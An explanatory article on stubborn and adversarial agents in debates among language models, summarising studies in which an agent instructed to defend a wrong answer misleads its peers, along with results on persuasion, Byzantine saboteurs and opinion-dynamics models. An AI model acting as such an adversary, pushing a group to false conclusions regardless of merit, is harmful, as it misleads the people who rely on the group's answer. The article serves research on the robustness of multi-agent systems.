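# Stubborn and adversarial agents in deliberation among language models

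## What are stubborn and adversarial agents, and why simulate them?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can discuss a question with one another. A researcher runs several copies of a model, called agents, and passes messages between them. Each agent may also be given a role. A stubborn agent keeps its position whatever the others write. An adversarial agent has instructions to bring the group to a given outcome regardless of its merits. Ordinary agents have no instructions to hold a position or mislead. Researchers study stubborn and adversarial agents because a single one can lower the accuracy of a whole group. Stubborn agents are also relevant to simulating moral discussions among people, since some people do not give way.

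Suppose six agents discuss whether a state school should excuse children from lessons about religions other than their parents' own. Five play citizens with mixed views who give reasons, concede points and adjust their positions. The sixth plays a man who believes that the school must not teach the other religions at all, and that he owes nobody an argument for this. He is a hardliner, meaning a simulated participant who rejects the duty to give and weigh reasons, whatever their view.

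The hardliner can have too much influence on this discussion in two ways. In capture, the five drift towards his demand because he repeats it every round, speaks last or speaks well, although his reasons add nothing. In derailment, they spend all their rounds answering him and reach no considered result. The discussion can also fail in the opposite direction through persona collapse, in which a model stops acting as the character in its instructions, often by agreeing with the others. The model playing the hardliner might turn polite by the third round, find merit on all sides and vote with the rest. This is easy to miss because the group seems to have won over an intolerant man, when the model had only stopped playing one.

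### How a multi-agent debate runs

The usual procedure, multi-agent debate, is based on *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which used an early ChatGPT model, mostly as three copies over two rounds. Each copy first answers the question alone and gives its reasoning. A program then pastes the other copies' answers into each copy's next prompt and asks for an updated response. This repeats for a set number of rounds, after which the experimenter takes the group's answer from the final responses.

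*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) puts the revision step in one line:

$$g_i^t \sim l_i\big(P(q,\ o_i^t,\ g_i^{t-1})\big)$$

In round *t*, agent *i* runs its model *l* on a debate prompt *P*. The prompt contains the question *q*, the other agents' responses *o* from the previous round, and the agent's own previous response *g*. The sign ∼ means the model samples its response at random, so the same debate can end differently on a second run. A stubborn agent is one that keeps the same answer regardless of *o*.

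Studies differ in how the group reaches its answer. Du and colleagues relied on the agents converging, which wasn't guaranteed but almost always happened in their runs. Other designs use a vote. In Ricaud and Galushko's *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), assemblies of simulated delegates drafted a constitution for a community of AI agents and voted on it clause by clause. The choice matters a good deal when one agent is a hardliner, because it can veto any decision that requires unanimity, but under majority rule it has to persuade the others or wear them down.

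Discussion helped the agents in the 2023 experiments. On arithmetic problems, a single agent got 67.0% right, a majority vote among agents that never talked got 69.0%, and debate got 81.8%. In some debates, every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still finished with the right one, which no vote over the opening answers could have achieved. Other debates converged on a wrong answer, which the agents then confidently affirmed. Du and colleagues found the models "agreeable", perhaps because of their training on human feedback. When the prompt presented the other agents' answers as additional advice, instead of as the basis for an updated answer, agents kept their own solutions longer and the final answers improved. Du and colleagues described such prompts as making the models more "stubborn", though these agents could still be convinced, unlike an agent that never changes its answer.

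Ordinary agents do not always change their answers so readily. In the two- and three-member debates of *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), members ended on the option they started with in 92.2–96.6% of cases. Prompts also differ, and one in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has each agent judge whether the others offer stronger evidence than its own, then state whether it keeps or changes its answer. An experimenter therefore needs to know how much a group's answers change without a stubborn agent before adding one.

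### Four kinds of difficulty

A difficult participant may hold an extreme view, refuse to update, argue persuasively for a fixed outcome, or sabotage the procedure. A real zealot may well do all four, but each can occur without the others and affects a discussion differently, which is a reason to write separate prompts for them.

A language model can easily be prompted to express extreme views. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, scores their responses to psychological questionnaires, decision scenarios and realistic tasks. A simple authoritarian system prompt (the standing instruction given to a model before a conversation) greatly increased these tendencies, and only two of 17 models were robust to it. Such scores measure which opinions a model will voice, but not whether it would drop them after one good objection from a peer, as people with shocking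 opinions sometimes do.

An agent can refuse to update without holding extreme views. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) ran debates among groups of six simulated Korean citizens on ordinary policy questions, such as whether to tackle environmental problems through stricter penalties or voluntary efforts. About half the agents changed sides over three rounds. Far fewer did when the researchers restated an agent's starting position in a single line, without telling it to be stubborn. This drop occurred in all six models in the study, whether the position was the agent's own survey answer or one the researchers had assigned.

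An agent that argues for a fixed outcome can help a discussion. *RedDebate* (2025), a system that uses debates among models to make their responses safer, includes a "Devil" agent told to reject its targets' answers, whether or not they are correct, to make the exchange more rigorous. A model can also argue as instructed without being convinced. In a supplementary test, *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* made challengers oppose whatever message they received. All their replies expressed disagreement, whereas 52.3% of the corresponding replies in free debate had expressed strong agreement. Yet the probability that one model, Qwen3.8-27B, gave to the option it held fell by only 2.5 percentage points.

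An agent can also sabotage a deliberation without holding a view. Computer scientists call a participant in a network Byzantine if it may fail or deceive in arbitrary ways. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) put one to four Byzantine agents among eight honest ones that had to agree on a value in which they had no stake. The group mostly failed to agree on any value, and rarely settled on a corrupted one. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) points out that hostile agents can delay a decision dramatically when several of them take the leading role in a row.

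However, deliberation can deadlock without a saboteur. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, groups of honest agents often failed to reach a valid agreement within the round limit, and larger groups did worse. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, likewise found that language-model agents can fail to agree in settings where classical theory guarantees that some algorithm would reach agreement. Attributing a deadlock to a hardliner therefore requires running the same deliberation without the hardliner for comparison. Ricaud and Galushko ran assemblies with and without an adversarial delegate, the "Hegemon", and found that almost all dissent on the core provisions came from the Hegemon. A single model played every delegate in a session, including the Hegemon, and Ricaud and Galushko report persona collapse as one of the failures.

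### Why put a hardliner in the room?

A council planning a citizens' assembly on assisted dying might want a cheap preview before it pays for the real thing. Jang and colleagues say simulated deliberation could show policymakers which arguments emerge, which groups might align and where disagreement persists. Their results are discouraging for a council that wants a forecast. In 2017 a South Korean panel deliberated on whether to resume construction of two nuclear reactors. Over its three-day session, support for resuming went from 59.3% to 59.2% of those who chose a side. Jang and colleagues simulated the deliberation with six models, using 498 agents per model built from real respondents' records. Support shifted by up to 18 points, and all six simulations ended with a majority in favour of halting construction. The researchers see more promise in using such debates to bring out arguments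 for people to inspect, although they had no benchmark for testing that use.

The same study suggests why a designer might add hardliners deliberately. Real publics include people who will not change their minds, though the steady Korean total does not show how many, since people may have switched sides in both directions. Simulated publics can lack even ordinary dissenters. On one question of family policy, practically all the personas played by GPT-6-sol, the study's main model, put flexible working ahead of higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of real respondents. A debate among those personas would have almost nobody to speak for a large minority of the Korean public, let alone for its most unyielding members. Leaving such people out makes agreement look easier and more complete than it would be, and leaves the procedure untested against the participants most likely to break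 it.

Deliberative theorists give reasons both for and against admitting a hardliner. The philosopher Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, holds that a moral norm can claim validity only if all concerned could accept it in a practical discourse, a discussion in which the better reasons alone decide. He sets four conditions for such a discussion: it excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution, everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute, participants mean what they say, and no coercion affects their "yes" or "no". The rule against exclusion favours admitting the hardliner, but much of the rest counts against him. Habermas starts from people who want to resolve their conflict through communication, and he requires them to be willing to revise their descriptions of themselves and others. A hardliner who thinks he owes nobody an argument has declined to take part, even if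 he is present. An adversary that defends its outcome regardless of merit will often fail the sincerity condition as well.

In *Pourquoi la démocratie délibérative est-elle différente ?*, the political theorists Gutmann and Thompson (2002) start from the principle that citizens owe one another justifications for the laws they collectively impose. Their chapter *What Deliberative Democracy Means* explains this reciprocity. Citizens should offer reasons that people looking for fair terms of cooperation could not reasonably reject, and the people they address must be able to understand those reasons. An appeal to revelation alone does not meet this standard. Some intolerant demands also fail because of their content. Gutmann and Thompson think a democracy faced with a call to exclude Jews or Black people from associations should confirm its commitment to nondiscrimination. They do not count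 such a call among the reasonable disagreements that citizens must learn to live with.

None of this rules out stubbornness itself. Gutmann and Thompson expect that on many questions people will keep their views however respectfully they deliberate, and they think an uncompromising position is most defensible when its holder has fairly tested it against the views of others. A citizen who hears everyone out, answers them and keeps her original view has deliberated, whereas the hardliner may keep the same view without deliberating. An experiment that records only final votes, or only whether an agent changed its position, cannot distinguish the two.

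Gutmann and Thompson also make inclusion the main test of whether deliberation is democratic, and they acknowledge a recurring objection to their theory that informal norms about proper deliberation can exclude people. Bächtiger and Beste (2017) argue in *Deliberative Citizens, (Non)Deliberative Politicians* that both citizens and politicians can deliberate when the institutions are appropriate, and that high-quality deliberation sometimes conflicts with democratic principles. If people's ability to deliberate depends on the setting, a designer who screens out poor deliberators in advance may exclude people who would have deliberated under a better procedure.

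The case for including hardliners in a simulation seems stronger than the case for leaving them out. Habermas's conditions define when an agreement would justify a norm, but they do not predict what will happen in an actual meeting when somebody ignores them. A simulation can at least probe that. With hardliners included, the designer cannot treat the outcome as justified merely because the agents reached it, but it is doubtful that agreement among language models could justify a norm anyway.

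### The missing answer key

Most of the experiments on stubborn and adversarial agents use questions whose correct answers are known independently of the debate, so the experimenter can score it. Du and colleagues gave their agents arithmetic and school mathematics problems, and used a chess engine to score their chess moves. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) instructs each agent in the opening prompt to select "the only correct answer". *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) uses logic puzzles in which every player is a knight, a knave or a spy, and its prompt forbids the answer "unknown".

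An answer key lets such studies count the cases in which a debate did harm, meaning that an agent started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one after debating an adversary. Without a key, the same change of mind is ambiguous. An agent that first wanted to excuse the children from the lessons and now wants to cancel the lessons may have yielded to pressure or recognised a better reason. Jang and colleagues argue that agreement is evidence of correctness where answers are verifiable, but that this does not transfer to deliberation.

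On Habermas's account, more data would not remove the difficulty. Agreement on a norm, under the right conditions, helps to make the norm valid, rather than just being evidence of its validity, as agreement about a fact is evidence of its truth. So there is nothing wholly separate from the discussion to check the norm against. A moral realist, who thinks that moral questions have answers regardless of what anyone agrees, will reject this, but even a realist has no undisputed list of those answers to give the experimenter.

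Findings about how agents change position carry over best to moral debates. Researchers don't need an answer key to measure how often agents give way, to whom, and after how many rounds, though agents may not yield as readily on a moral question as on a sum. Findings about accuracy do not carry over in the same way, because a moral debate has no agreed right answers to count. Researchers can still compare runs with and without the hardliner to see what it changed, even if they cannot tell whether the change was for the worse.

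Measuring a hardliner's effect takes many repetitions because agents change their answers even without a hardliner or any discussion. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-6-sol's personas the same survey again, without any debate, 16% of the answers changed. In five of the six models, groups whose members saw only their own earlier turns ended at nearly the same positions, on average, as groups that debated. A researcher who compared only one run with a hardliner to one without could easily attribute to the hardliner changes that would have happened anyway.

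## How far can one adversary mislead a small debate?

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how much damage a single adversary can do in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*. Three copies of one model debated for three rounds and then took a majority vote. Two were ordinary agents, while the third was told to defend a wrong answer and reminded after each round to keep it, which made it both adversarial and stubborn. The researchers sampled 100 questions from each of four sets: MMLU (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and Scalr (questions before the US Supreme Court). They ran the evaluation five times.

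In one of their debates, copies of GPT-3.5 discussed why programs written in C and C++ are prone to buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than the reserved memory can hold. Both ordinary agents began with the right answer, that some built-in functions do not check the length of text. The adversary argued that the cause was a missing check on external memory. One ordinary agent switched in the second round, calling the adversary's answer "more encompassing". The other switched in the third round, when both responses it read supported the wrong answer.

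Amayuelas and colleagues used two measures:

$$\Delta \mathrm{Acc} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{last round}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{first round}} \qquad \Delta \mathrm{Agr} = \mathrm{Agr}_{\text{last round}} - \mathrm{Agr}_{\text{first round}}$$

Accuracy (Acc) is the share of questions that the majority vote gets right. Agreement (Agr) is the average share of the other agents whose answer matches the adversary's. If accuracy falls while agreement rises, the other agents have probably switched to the adversary's answer rather than to other wrong answers. Each cell below gives the change in accuracy, then the change in agreement, in percentage points.

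| Model in all three roles | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA | Scalr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.6 / −10.4 | −6.0 / −10.0 | −5.6 / −4.7 | +8.8 / −5.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 / +40.1 | −29.6 / +27.5 | −20.0 / +39.8 | −22.2 / +35.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 / +32.9 | −25.4 / +39.1 | −23.2 / +42.9 | −14.4 / +41.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 / +17.7 | −23.2 / +20.0 | −11.8 / +26.5 | −9.4 / +29.9 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 / +19.4 | −8.6 / +9.8 | −9.0 / +23.4 | −10.6 / +23.3 |

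GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 20 to 30 points on every dataset. On TruthfulQA, its ordinary agents were right 55.5% of the time in the first round, 41.4% in the second and 28.3% in the third. GPT-4o's accuracy changed little by comparison, and its agreement with the adversary fell on all four datasets.

These figures leave out some of the harm, because an adversary damages a vote even if it persuades nobody. Amayuelas and colleagues consider three agents that each have an independent 80% chance of being right. Their majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. If one of them always votes for a wrong answer, the majority is right only when both of the others are, with probability 0.8² = 0.64. The group loses 25.6 percentage points before any discussion. The table starts from a first-round vote that already includes the adversary, so it mostly captures what happened in the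 discussion. Someone simulating the debate about the school should likewise count the five citizens' votes separately from the hardliner's, to avoid mistaking his own vote for influence on theirs.

GPT-4o's resistance is less impressive because its adversary, also GPT-4o, played its role poorly. On MMLU, the adversary gave the right answer, against its instructions, in 33% of its opening responses and 16% of its final ones. Whenever it returned to its assigned answer, it stopped agreeing with peers who were right, which probably explains much of the fall in agreement. These switches also help explain the 6-point drop in the MMLU vote's accuracy, since the ordinary agents' own accuracy fell only from 85.0% to 83.5%. Because the same model played every role, we can't tell from these debates whether the ordinary agents resisted well or the adversary argued badly. In the opening round, GPT-4o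 strayed from its assigned answer more often than any other model on all four sets, which is a concern for anyone who wants a capable model to play a stubborn agent.

Longer debates on TruthfulQA did not help. In runs of up to nine rounds, agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Final accuracy was close to zero with two agents, one of them the adversary, and rose as the group grew to six. But accuracy still fell by about the same proportion from round to round, so the extra agents may have reduced the weight of the adversary's vote more than its influence on the other agents.

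Better arguments made the adversary somewhat more effective. When it could choose the most convincing of several drafts, GPT-3.5's loss on TruthfulQA grew from 25.6 to 32.4 points, and GPT-4o's small gain became a loss of 5 points. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) found similar effects in *When collaboration fails*, where a single persuasive adversary lowered overall accuracy by 10–40% and raised consensus on wrong answers by more than 30%. They also found that selecting among drafts or adding retrieved documents, even poor ones, could make flawed arguments seem more credible. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably protect the group, and neither did simple defensive prompts.

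### How much do numbers matter?

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) dropped the repeated rounds and varied the number of adversaries. One agent read the answers of five peers, each with a one-sentence reason, and then gave a final answer. Anywhere from zero to all five peers were adversaries, all arguing for the same wrong option. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

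Some of the questions came from BBQ, a social bias benchmark that presents each situation in two versions, one with enough information to answer the question and one without, where the right answer is that nobody can tell. The table shows the deciding agent's accuracy, in per cent, on questions about race and ethnicity. The adversaries were copies of GPT-4o in every row. The second deciding agent, o4-mini, is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers.

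| Deciding agent and question type | 0 adversaries | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text settles it | 99.2 | 99.0 | 97.5 | 79.2 | 59.7 | 51.6 |
| o4-mini, text settles it | 99.5 | 99.3 | 98.8 | 88.4 | 82.6 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4o, text leaves it open | 99.0 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 88.2 | 47.4 | 23.7 |
| o4-mini, text leaves it open | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 66.8 | 54.7 | 27.8 |

A lone adversary lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by no more than about three points on any task in the study. Larger losses came when adversaries made up a majority of its five peers. Weaker models could be misled by fewer adversaries. Qwen2.5 7B lost five points to a single adversary on the BBQ gender questions whose answers are given in the text. Accuracy dropped especially sharply on a yes-or-no task that asked whether a request needed an external tool. Qwen2.5 14B was right 56.0% of the time with one adversary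 and 8.8% with three, far below chance.

Ko and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a majority that was plainly wrong. Some of this has a simpler explanation. The deciding agent had no earlier answer of its own to defend, and its instructions were to combine the other agents' responses into one conclusion, so it was arguably doing what it was asked to do when it followed the majority. In one example, a witness reports that a man threw a bottle at a bartender who had refused to serve him, and the question is who started the fight. The deciding agent answered that nobody could tell, and gave as a reason that most responses supported this.

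In the school debate, these results suggest that one hardliner among five peers would barely shift a capable model that hears him once and then decides. He would become dangerous after winning over two of the others. Similarly, in the buffer overflow debate, the last ordinary agent gave in only after the other had joined the adversary.

### Expertise, length and style

Ko and colleagues also changed which model wrote the adversaries' arguments. They call this "perceived expertise", although the adversaries did not have to claim any credentials and the deciding agent saw only better or worse arguments. Against three adversaries of its own size, Qwen2.5 7B scored 29.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Against three copies of Qwen2.5 14B, it scored 22.6%. Qwen2.5 14B scored 31.3% against adversaries of its own size and 37.4% against the smaller model. GPT-4o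 was a slightly weaker adversary than Qwen2.5 14B. The 7B model scored 25.2% against it, and Ko and colleagues suggest that models are more easily swayed by arguments from their own family. With only one adversary, switching from the 7B to the 14B model lowered the score on the same benchmark by just over a point, so better arguments mainly increased the harm done by a majority.

A lone adversary was more misleading when it argued at greater length, but only on some questions. On BBQ gender questions where the text gives the answer, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 71.9% as the adversary's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, or from about 53 words to 254. When the text didn't give the answer, the longer argument made almost no difference. On MMLU-Pro, it lowered each Qwen model's accuracy by less than three points.

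*Disagreements in Reasoning* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that length alone can make a message more persuasive. In the main test, one model defended a wrong answer, and a second model, which had first answered correctly, read the defence and answered again. When the persuader was a reasoning model, including its intermediate steps in the message raised its success rate from 46.3% to 65.8%. Replacing those steps with meaningless padding of the same length still raised it to 62.3%. Zhao and colleagues credit the coherence of the reasoning, but padding alone produced most of the gain. Content did matter when it clashed with the message, since mismatched reasoning from another model cut the success rate to 32.4%.

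A longer text does not always favour the false side. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, gave a judge one true and one false answer to each TruthfulQA question, with an argument for each. They tested five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the same model played both debaters and the judge. They weighted each mistake by the judge's confidence:

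$$\text{CW-POR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{judge picks the false answer to question } i]\; c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

The confidence *c* is the judge's rating of itself multiplied by the probability it assigned to its choice. A judge that rates itself 4 out of 5 and assigns its choice a probability of 0.92 has a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. Confident errors were rarest when both sides had a limit of 90 to 120 words. With higher limits, results differed between models, and some made more confident errors again. Here both the true and the false argument could be longer, whereas Ko and colleagues lengthened only the adversary's.

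Agarwal and Khanna conclude that persuasive style can override truth, but their design does not isolate the effect of style. The debater with the true answer had to stay neutral, while its opponent could be forceful and emotional. No debater defended the false answer neutrally for comparison. One question was to name a historic Spanish football club with a white and black kit whose name begins with "Real". The correct answer is Real Union, but a small model might well choose the false answer, Real Madrid, without any rhetoric.

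Ko and colleagues had three adversaries stress their own credibility, present structured logic or appeal to emotion, and compared each style with a neutral baseline of three adversaries that used none of them. Qwen2.5 7B did no worse against the styled arguments, and did slightly better on some BBQ questions. Qwen2.5 14B lost accuracy across MMLU-Pro when the adversaries stressed credibility or logic. On BBQ, all three styles lowered its accuracy, by up to 7 points, when the text left the answer open, but none did when the text settled it. These effects are small compared with those of adding adversaries, and they were measured in debates where the majority was already wrong.

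### What does persistence add?

Ko and colleagues, Agarwal and Khanna, and Zhao and colleagues in their main test let the target hear the case for a false answer only once before deciding, so their results can't show what repetition does. Amayuelas and colleagues used an adversary that argued in every round, and accuracy fell further in the third round than in the second for several of their models. But their adversary also wrote new arguments and rebuttals each time, and by the third round an agent it had persuaded was often arguing for its answer too. To isolate the effect of persistence, an experimenter would need to compare an adversary that only restates its position with one that argues once and then falls silent. Simple mathematical models of opinion change predict that an agent gains influence just by never updating its opinion.

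*A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* offers some indirect evidence, although it planted no adversary. Three models debated which disease, if any, a photographed plant had. Grok-4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning for 324 of its own changes of verdict, and GPT-4.1 did so for 122. These counts suggest that Grok influenced the other models despite being stubborn and often mistaken. Stubbornness clearly wasn't the only source of influence, since Qwen-VL cited GPT-4.1 for 882 changes, and GPT-4.1 changed its own verdict much more readily than Grok did. The reason a model cites for changing its answer also may not be what changed it.

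Persistence and numbers probably reinforce each other. Zhao and colleagues also arranged models in chains, in which one model persuaded a second and the second then tried to persuade a third. In some chains, the third model was more likely to change its answer than when the first model addressed it directly. In others the influence faded, and the indirect route was less often the stronger one on factual questions. A stubborn model that converts a suitable participant may therefore gain both a vote and help persuading the others.

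In the evidence so far, the number of agents backing a wrong answer has the largest and clearest effect, since a wrong majority could reverse the answers of models that had withstood a single adversary. Rhetoric has a smaller effect that varies with the model and the question, and length seems to matter at least as much as tone. There are also steady losses across rounds, but nobody has yet shown how much of this is due to repetition.

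### Do stronger models resist better?

Zhao and colleagues had seven models try to persuade one another one on one, testing some with their reasoning mode both on and off. Weaker models generally gave way more often, while the persuader's ability mattered much less. Letting the target reason before answering reduced successful persuasion on factual questions by 7.8% on average, and by 29.7% when the persuader's message included its intermediate steps. Asking ordinary models to think step by step also helped, but only slightly.

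The advantage is much less reliable against several adversaries. On BBQ questions that the text answers, o4-mini held up better than GPT-4o at every number of adversaries. On questions that the text leaves open, o4-mini fell to 66.8% when three of the five peers were adversaries, while GPT-4o was still at 88.2%. On many tasks, the larger Qwen model was steadier than the smaller one against one or two adversaries, but dropped more sharply once adversaries were in the majority. Credibility and logic could also sway the larger model but not the smaller one. Ko and colleagues suggest that models that pick up more social nuance may be easier to influence through it.

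A stronger model also makes a stronger adversary, so upgrading every agent in a simulation does not necessarily make the group safer. Ko and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and their results may not hold for current ones.

### What changes when the question is moral?

Zhao and colleagues repeated their test with 1,000 debatable claims, which a model could support, oppose or treat neutrally. Models were easier to persuade on these than on factual questions, but the two tests were not equally hard. The persuader had to move the target from the right answer to a particular wrong one on factual questions, but only had to move a target from support or opposition to neutrality on debatable claims. Becoming neutral is a much smaller step than accepting a hardliner's demand, so the result doesn't show that a moral debate would be easier to capture.

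Ordinary agents in the factual experiments also have little reason to hold out. Two agents that picked the right cause of buffer overflows have no stake in the answer, whereas a simulated parent in the school debate holds a view as part of its role. That might make the parent harder to persuade, or the parent might still give in after three rounds of pressure. On either kind of question, one agent could give way and leave the next facing two opponents. The 20 to 30 points that GPT-3.5 lost measure accuracy, so they do not carry over to the school debate.

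A measure of accuracy also does not detect a hardliner who persuades nobody but stops the group from deciding. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* paired a team leader with a misleading adviser and recorded whether the leader rejected the bad advice, accepted it or reached no decision. The same scoring could help in a moral simulation, where failure to reach a decision would count as one form of derailment.

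## Why does an agent that never updates gain influence?

An agent can gain influence by refusing to update, even if its arguments are no better than anyone else's. Suppose three agents rate a proposal from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). One always stays at 1. The other two start at 0, and in each round they move to the mean of all three ratings. Their ratings rise to 0.33 after one round, 0.56 after two, 0.70 after three and about 0.98 after ten. If the agent at 1 had averaged as well, all three would have reached 0.33 in the first round and stayed there.

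The stubborn agent offers no reasons in this example. It wins because no other agent stays fixed at 0. In each round, the two ordinary agents average their current positions with the stubborn agent's unchanged 1, which shrinks their distance from 1 by a third. After *t* rounds they stand at 1 − (2/3)^*t*. The losses in Amayuelas and colleagues' longer debates followed a similar pattern.

The statistician Morris DeGroot published a general model of repeated averaging in 1974:

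$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

Here *x*ⱼ(*t*) is agent *j*'s opinion in round *t*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of attention that agent *i* gives to agent *j*. Agents can also give attention to themselves, and each agent's shares are never negative and add up to 1. If influence can travel from every agent to every other, directly or through intermediaries, and at least one agent gives some attention to itself, the group converges on a weighted average of the starting opinions. An agent's starting opinion has more weight in this average if many others listen to that agent, especially if those others are influential. In DeGroot's model, a stubborn agent is one that gives all its attention to itself.

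*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali et al., 2026) applies a known result about stubborn agents to groups of language models. If exactly one agent is wholly stubborn and the others have no attachment to their starting beliefs, every agent its influence can reach eventually adopts its position. The stubborn agent needs no special competence or reputation. If the others give it little attention, they still adopt its position, but more slowly.

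Because of this delay, a short debate can end well before a takeover that is certain in the long run. Suppose five ordinary agents start at 0 and a sixth agent stays at 1. If each ordinary agent divides its attention equally among the other five agents, the ordinary agents reach 0.89 after ten rounds. If each instead gives half the weight to its own current opinion and divides the other half equally among the others, they reach only 0.27 after three rounds and 0.65 after ten.

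With two stubborn agents at opposite ends of an opinion scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary agents settle somewhere between them. If both stubborn agents receive equal attention, every ordinary agent ends at 0.5, regardless of its initial opinion. So a designer who adds a second stubborn agent to balance the first may get a result that looks moderate but is unaffected by the ordinary agents' initial opinions.

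### Attachment to a starting belief

People do not usually forget where they started. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended DeGroot's model by adding a permanent pull towards each agent's starting belief. Abedini and colleagues write the update as follows:

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\,\alpha_i\, b_i(t) + (1-\gamma_i)(1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)$$

The new belief of agent *i*, *b*ᵢ(*t*+1), has three parts:

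- The starting belief *s*ᵢ has weight γᵢ, the agent's stubbornness, between 0 and 1.
- The current belief *b*ᵢ(*t*) receives a share αᵢ of the remaining weight. This is the agent's resistance to changing its mind from one round to the next.
- The peers' current beliefs *b*ⱼ(*t*) receive the rest, divided according to the attention shares *w*ᵢⱼ.

In the debate about religion lessons, a parent and four other citizens start at 0.2 on a scale from 0 (keep the lessons) to 1 (cancel them), while the hardliner stays at 1. The parent gives each of her five peers equal attention, so the average she hears is 0.36. With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, her next belief is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.264. If the other four citizens have the same γ and α, all five eventually settle at about 0.43. With γ = 0, they would settle at 1.

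The starting belief can represent more than a first answer. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) suggests that agents may stay anchored to it because something that shaped the group in the past still affects them. For the parent, that influence could be her faith or her own schooling. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of such models, treats the starting belief as private and fixed, and the changing one as the opinion the agent expresses. On this reading, the parent expresses 0.43 at the end but still privately holds 0.2.

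Once beliefs stop changing, the rule becomes simpler. Setting *b*ᵢ(*t*+1) equal to *b*ᵢ(*t*) and collecting terms gives

$$b_i = (1-\psi_i)\,s_i + \psi_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j, \qquad \psi_i = \frac{(1-\gamma_i)(1-\alpha_i)}{1-(1-\gamma_i)\,\alpha_i}$$

An agent's susceptibility, ψ, is the effective weight it gives to its peers relative to its own starting belief. At 0 the agent ignores its peers, and at 1 it keeps none of its starting belief. The parent's susceptibility is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

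The formula also distinguishes being slow to change from having a lasting attachment to a starting view. If γ is 0, ψ is 1 for every α below 1, so an agent that changes its mind slowly but has no such attachment eventually adopts the stubborn agent's position. Even a little attachment prevents it from adopting that position fully. Slower updating then also reduces the stubborn agent's influence. With γ at 0.2, raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers ψ from 0.67 to 0.29. A simulated citizen who barely moves in three rounds could be slow or attached, and only a longer run would show which.

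### Where the hardliner sits

Abedini and colleagues calculated how much a wholly stubborn agent contributes to the group's final average in three communication networks. The first is fully connected, so every agent reads every other agent's messages. The other two are stars, in which one agent at the hub exchanges messages with all the others, and the agents at the edge never read one another's messages directly. The stubborn agent is at the hub in one star and at the edge in the other.

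The fully connected case takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the stubborn agent stays at *s*ₐ. Each ordinary agent has susceptibility ψ, gives a share *w* of its attention to the stubborn agent, and divides the rest equally among the other ordinary agents. Let *s̄* be the ordinary agents' average starting belief and *b̄* their average final belief. Averaging the settled rule over the ordinary agents gives

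$$\bar b = (1-\psi)\,\bar s + \psi\,\big[\,w\,s_a + (1-w)\,\bar b\,\big]$$

The average *b̄* appears on both sides because the ordinary agents also listen to one another. Solving for it gives

$$\bar b = \frac{(1-\psi)\,\bar s + \psi w\, s_a}{1-\psi(1-w)}$$

The stubborn agent's weight in the ordinary agents' beliefs is therefore *q* = ψ*w* / (1 − ψ(1 − *w*)). With six agents, equal attention (*w* = 0.2) and ψ = 0.8, this is 0.16/0.36, or 0.44. Of that, 0.16 is the stubborn agent's direct influence on each ordinary agent, and the other 0.28 comes from ordinary agents passing that influence on to one another.

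The final average of all *N* agents also includes the stubborn agent's own belief, which makes up 1/*N* of it. Its total share is

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{\psi w}{1-\psi(1-w)}$$

which comes to 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.44, or 0.54. For the two star networks, Abedini and colleagues find

$$r_{\text{hub}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\psi \qquad r_{\text{edge}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{w\psi\,\big(1+(N-2)\psi\big)}{N\,\big(1-\psi^2(1-w)\big)}$$

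When the stubborn agent is at the hub, the result doesn't depend on *w*, because the agents at the edge have nobody else to listen to. A stubborn agent at the edge reaches the others only through the hub, which mixes that agent's message with four others and with the hub's own starting belief. The other edge agents then dilute the message again.

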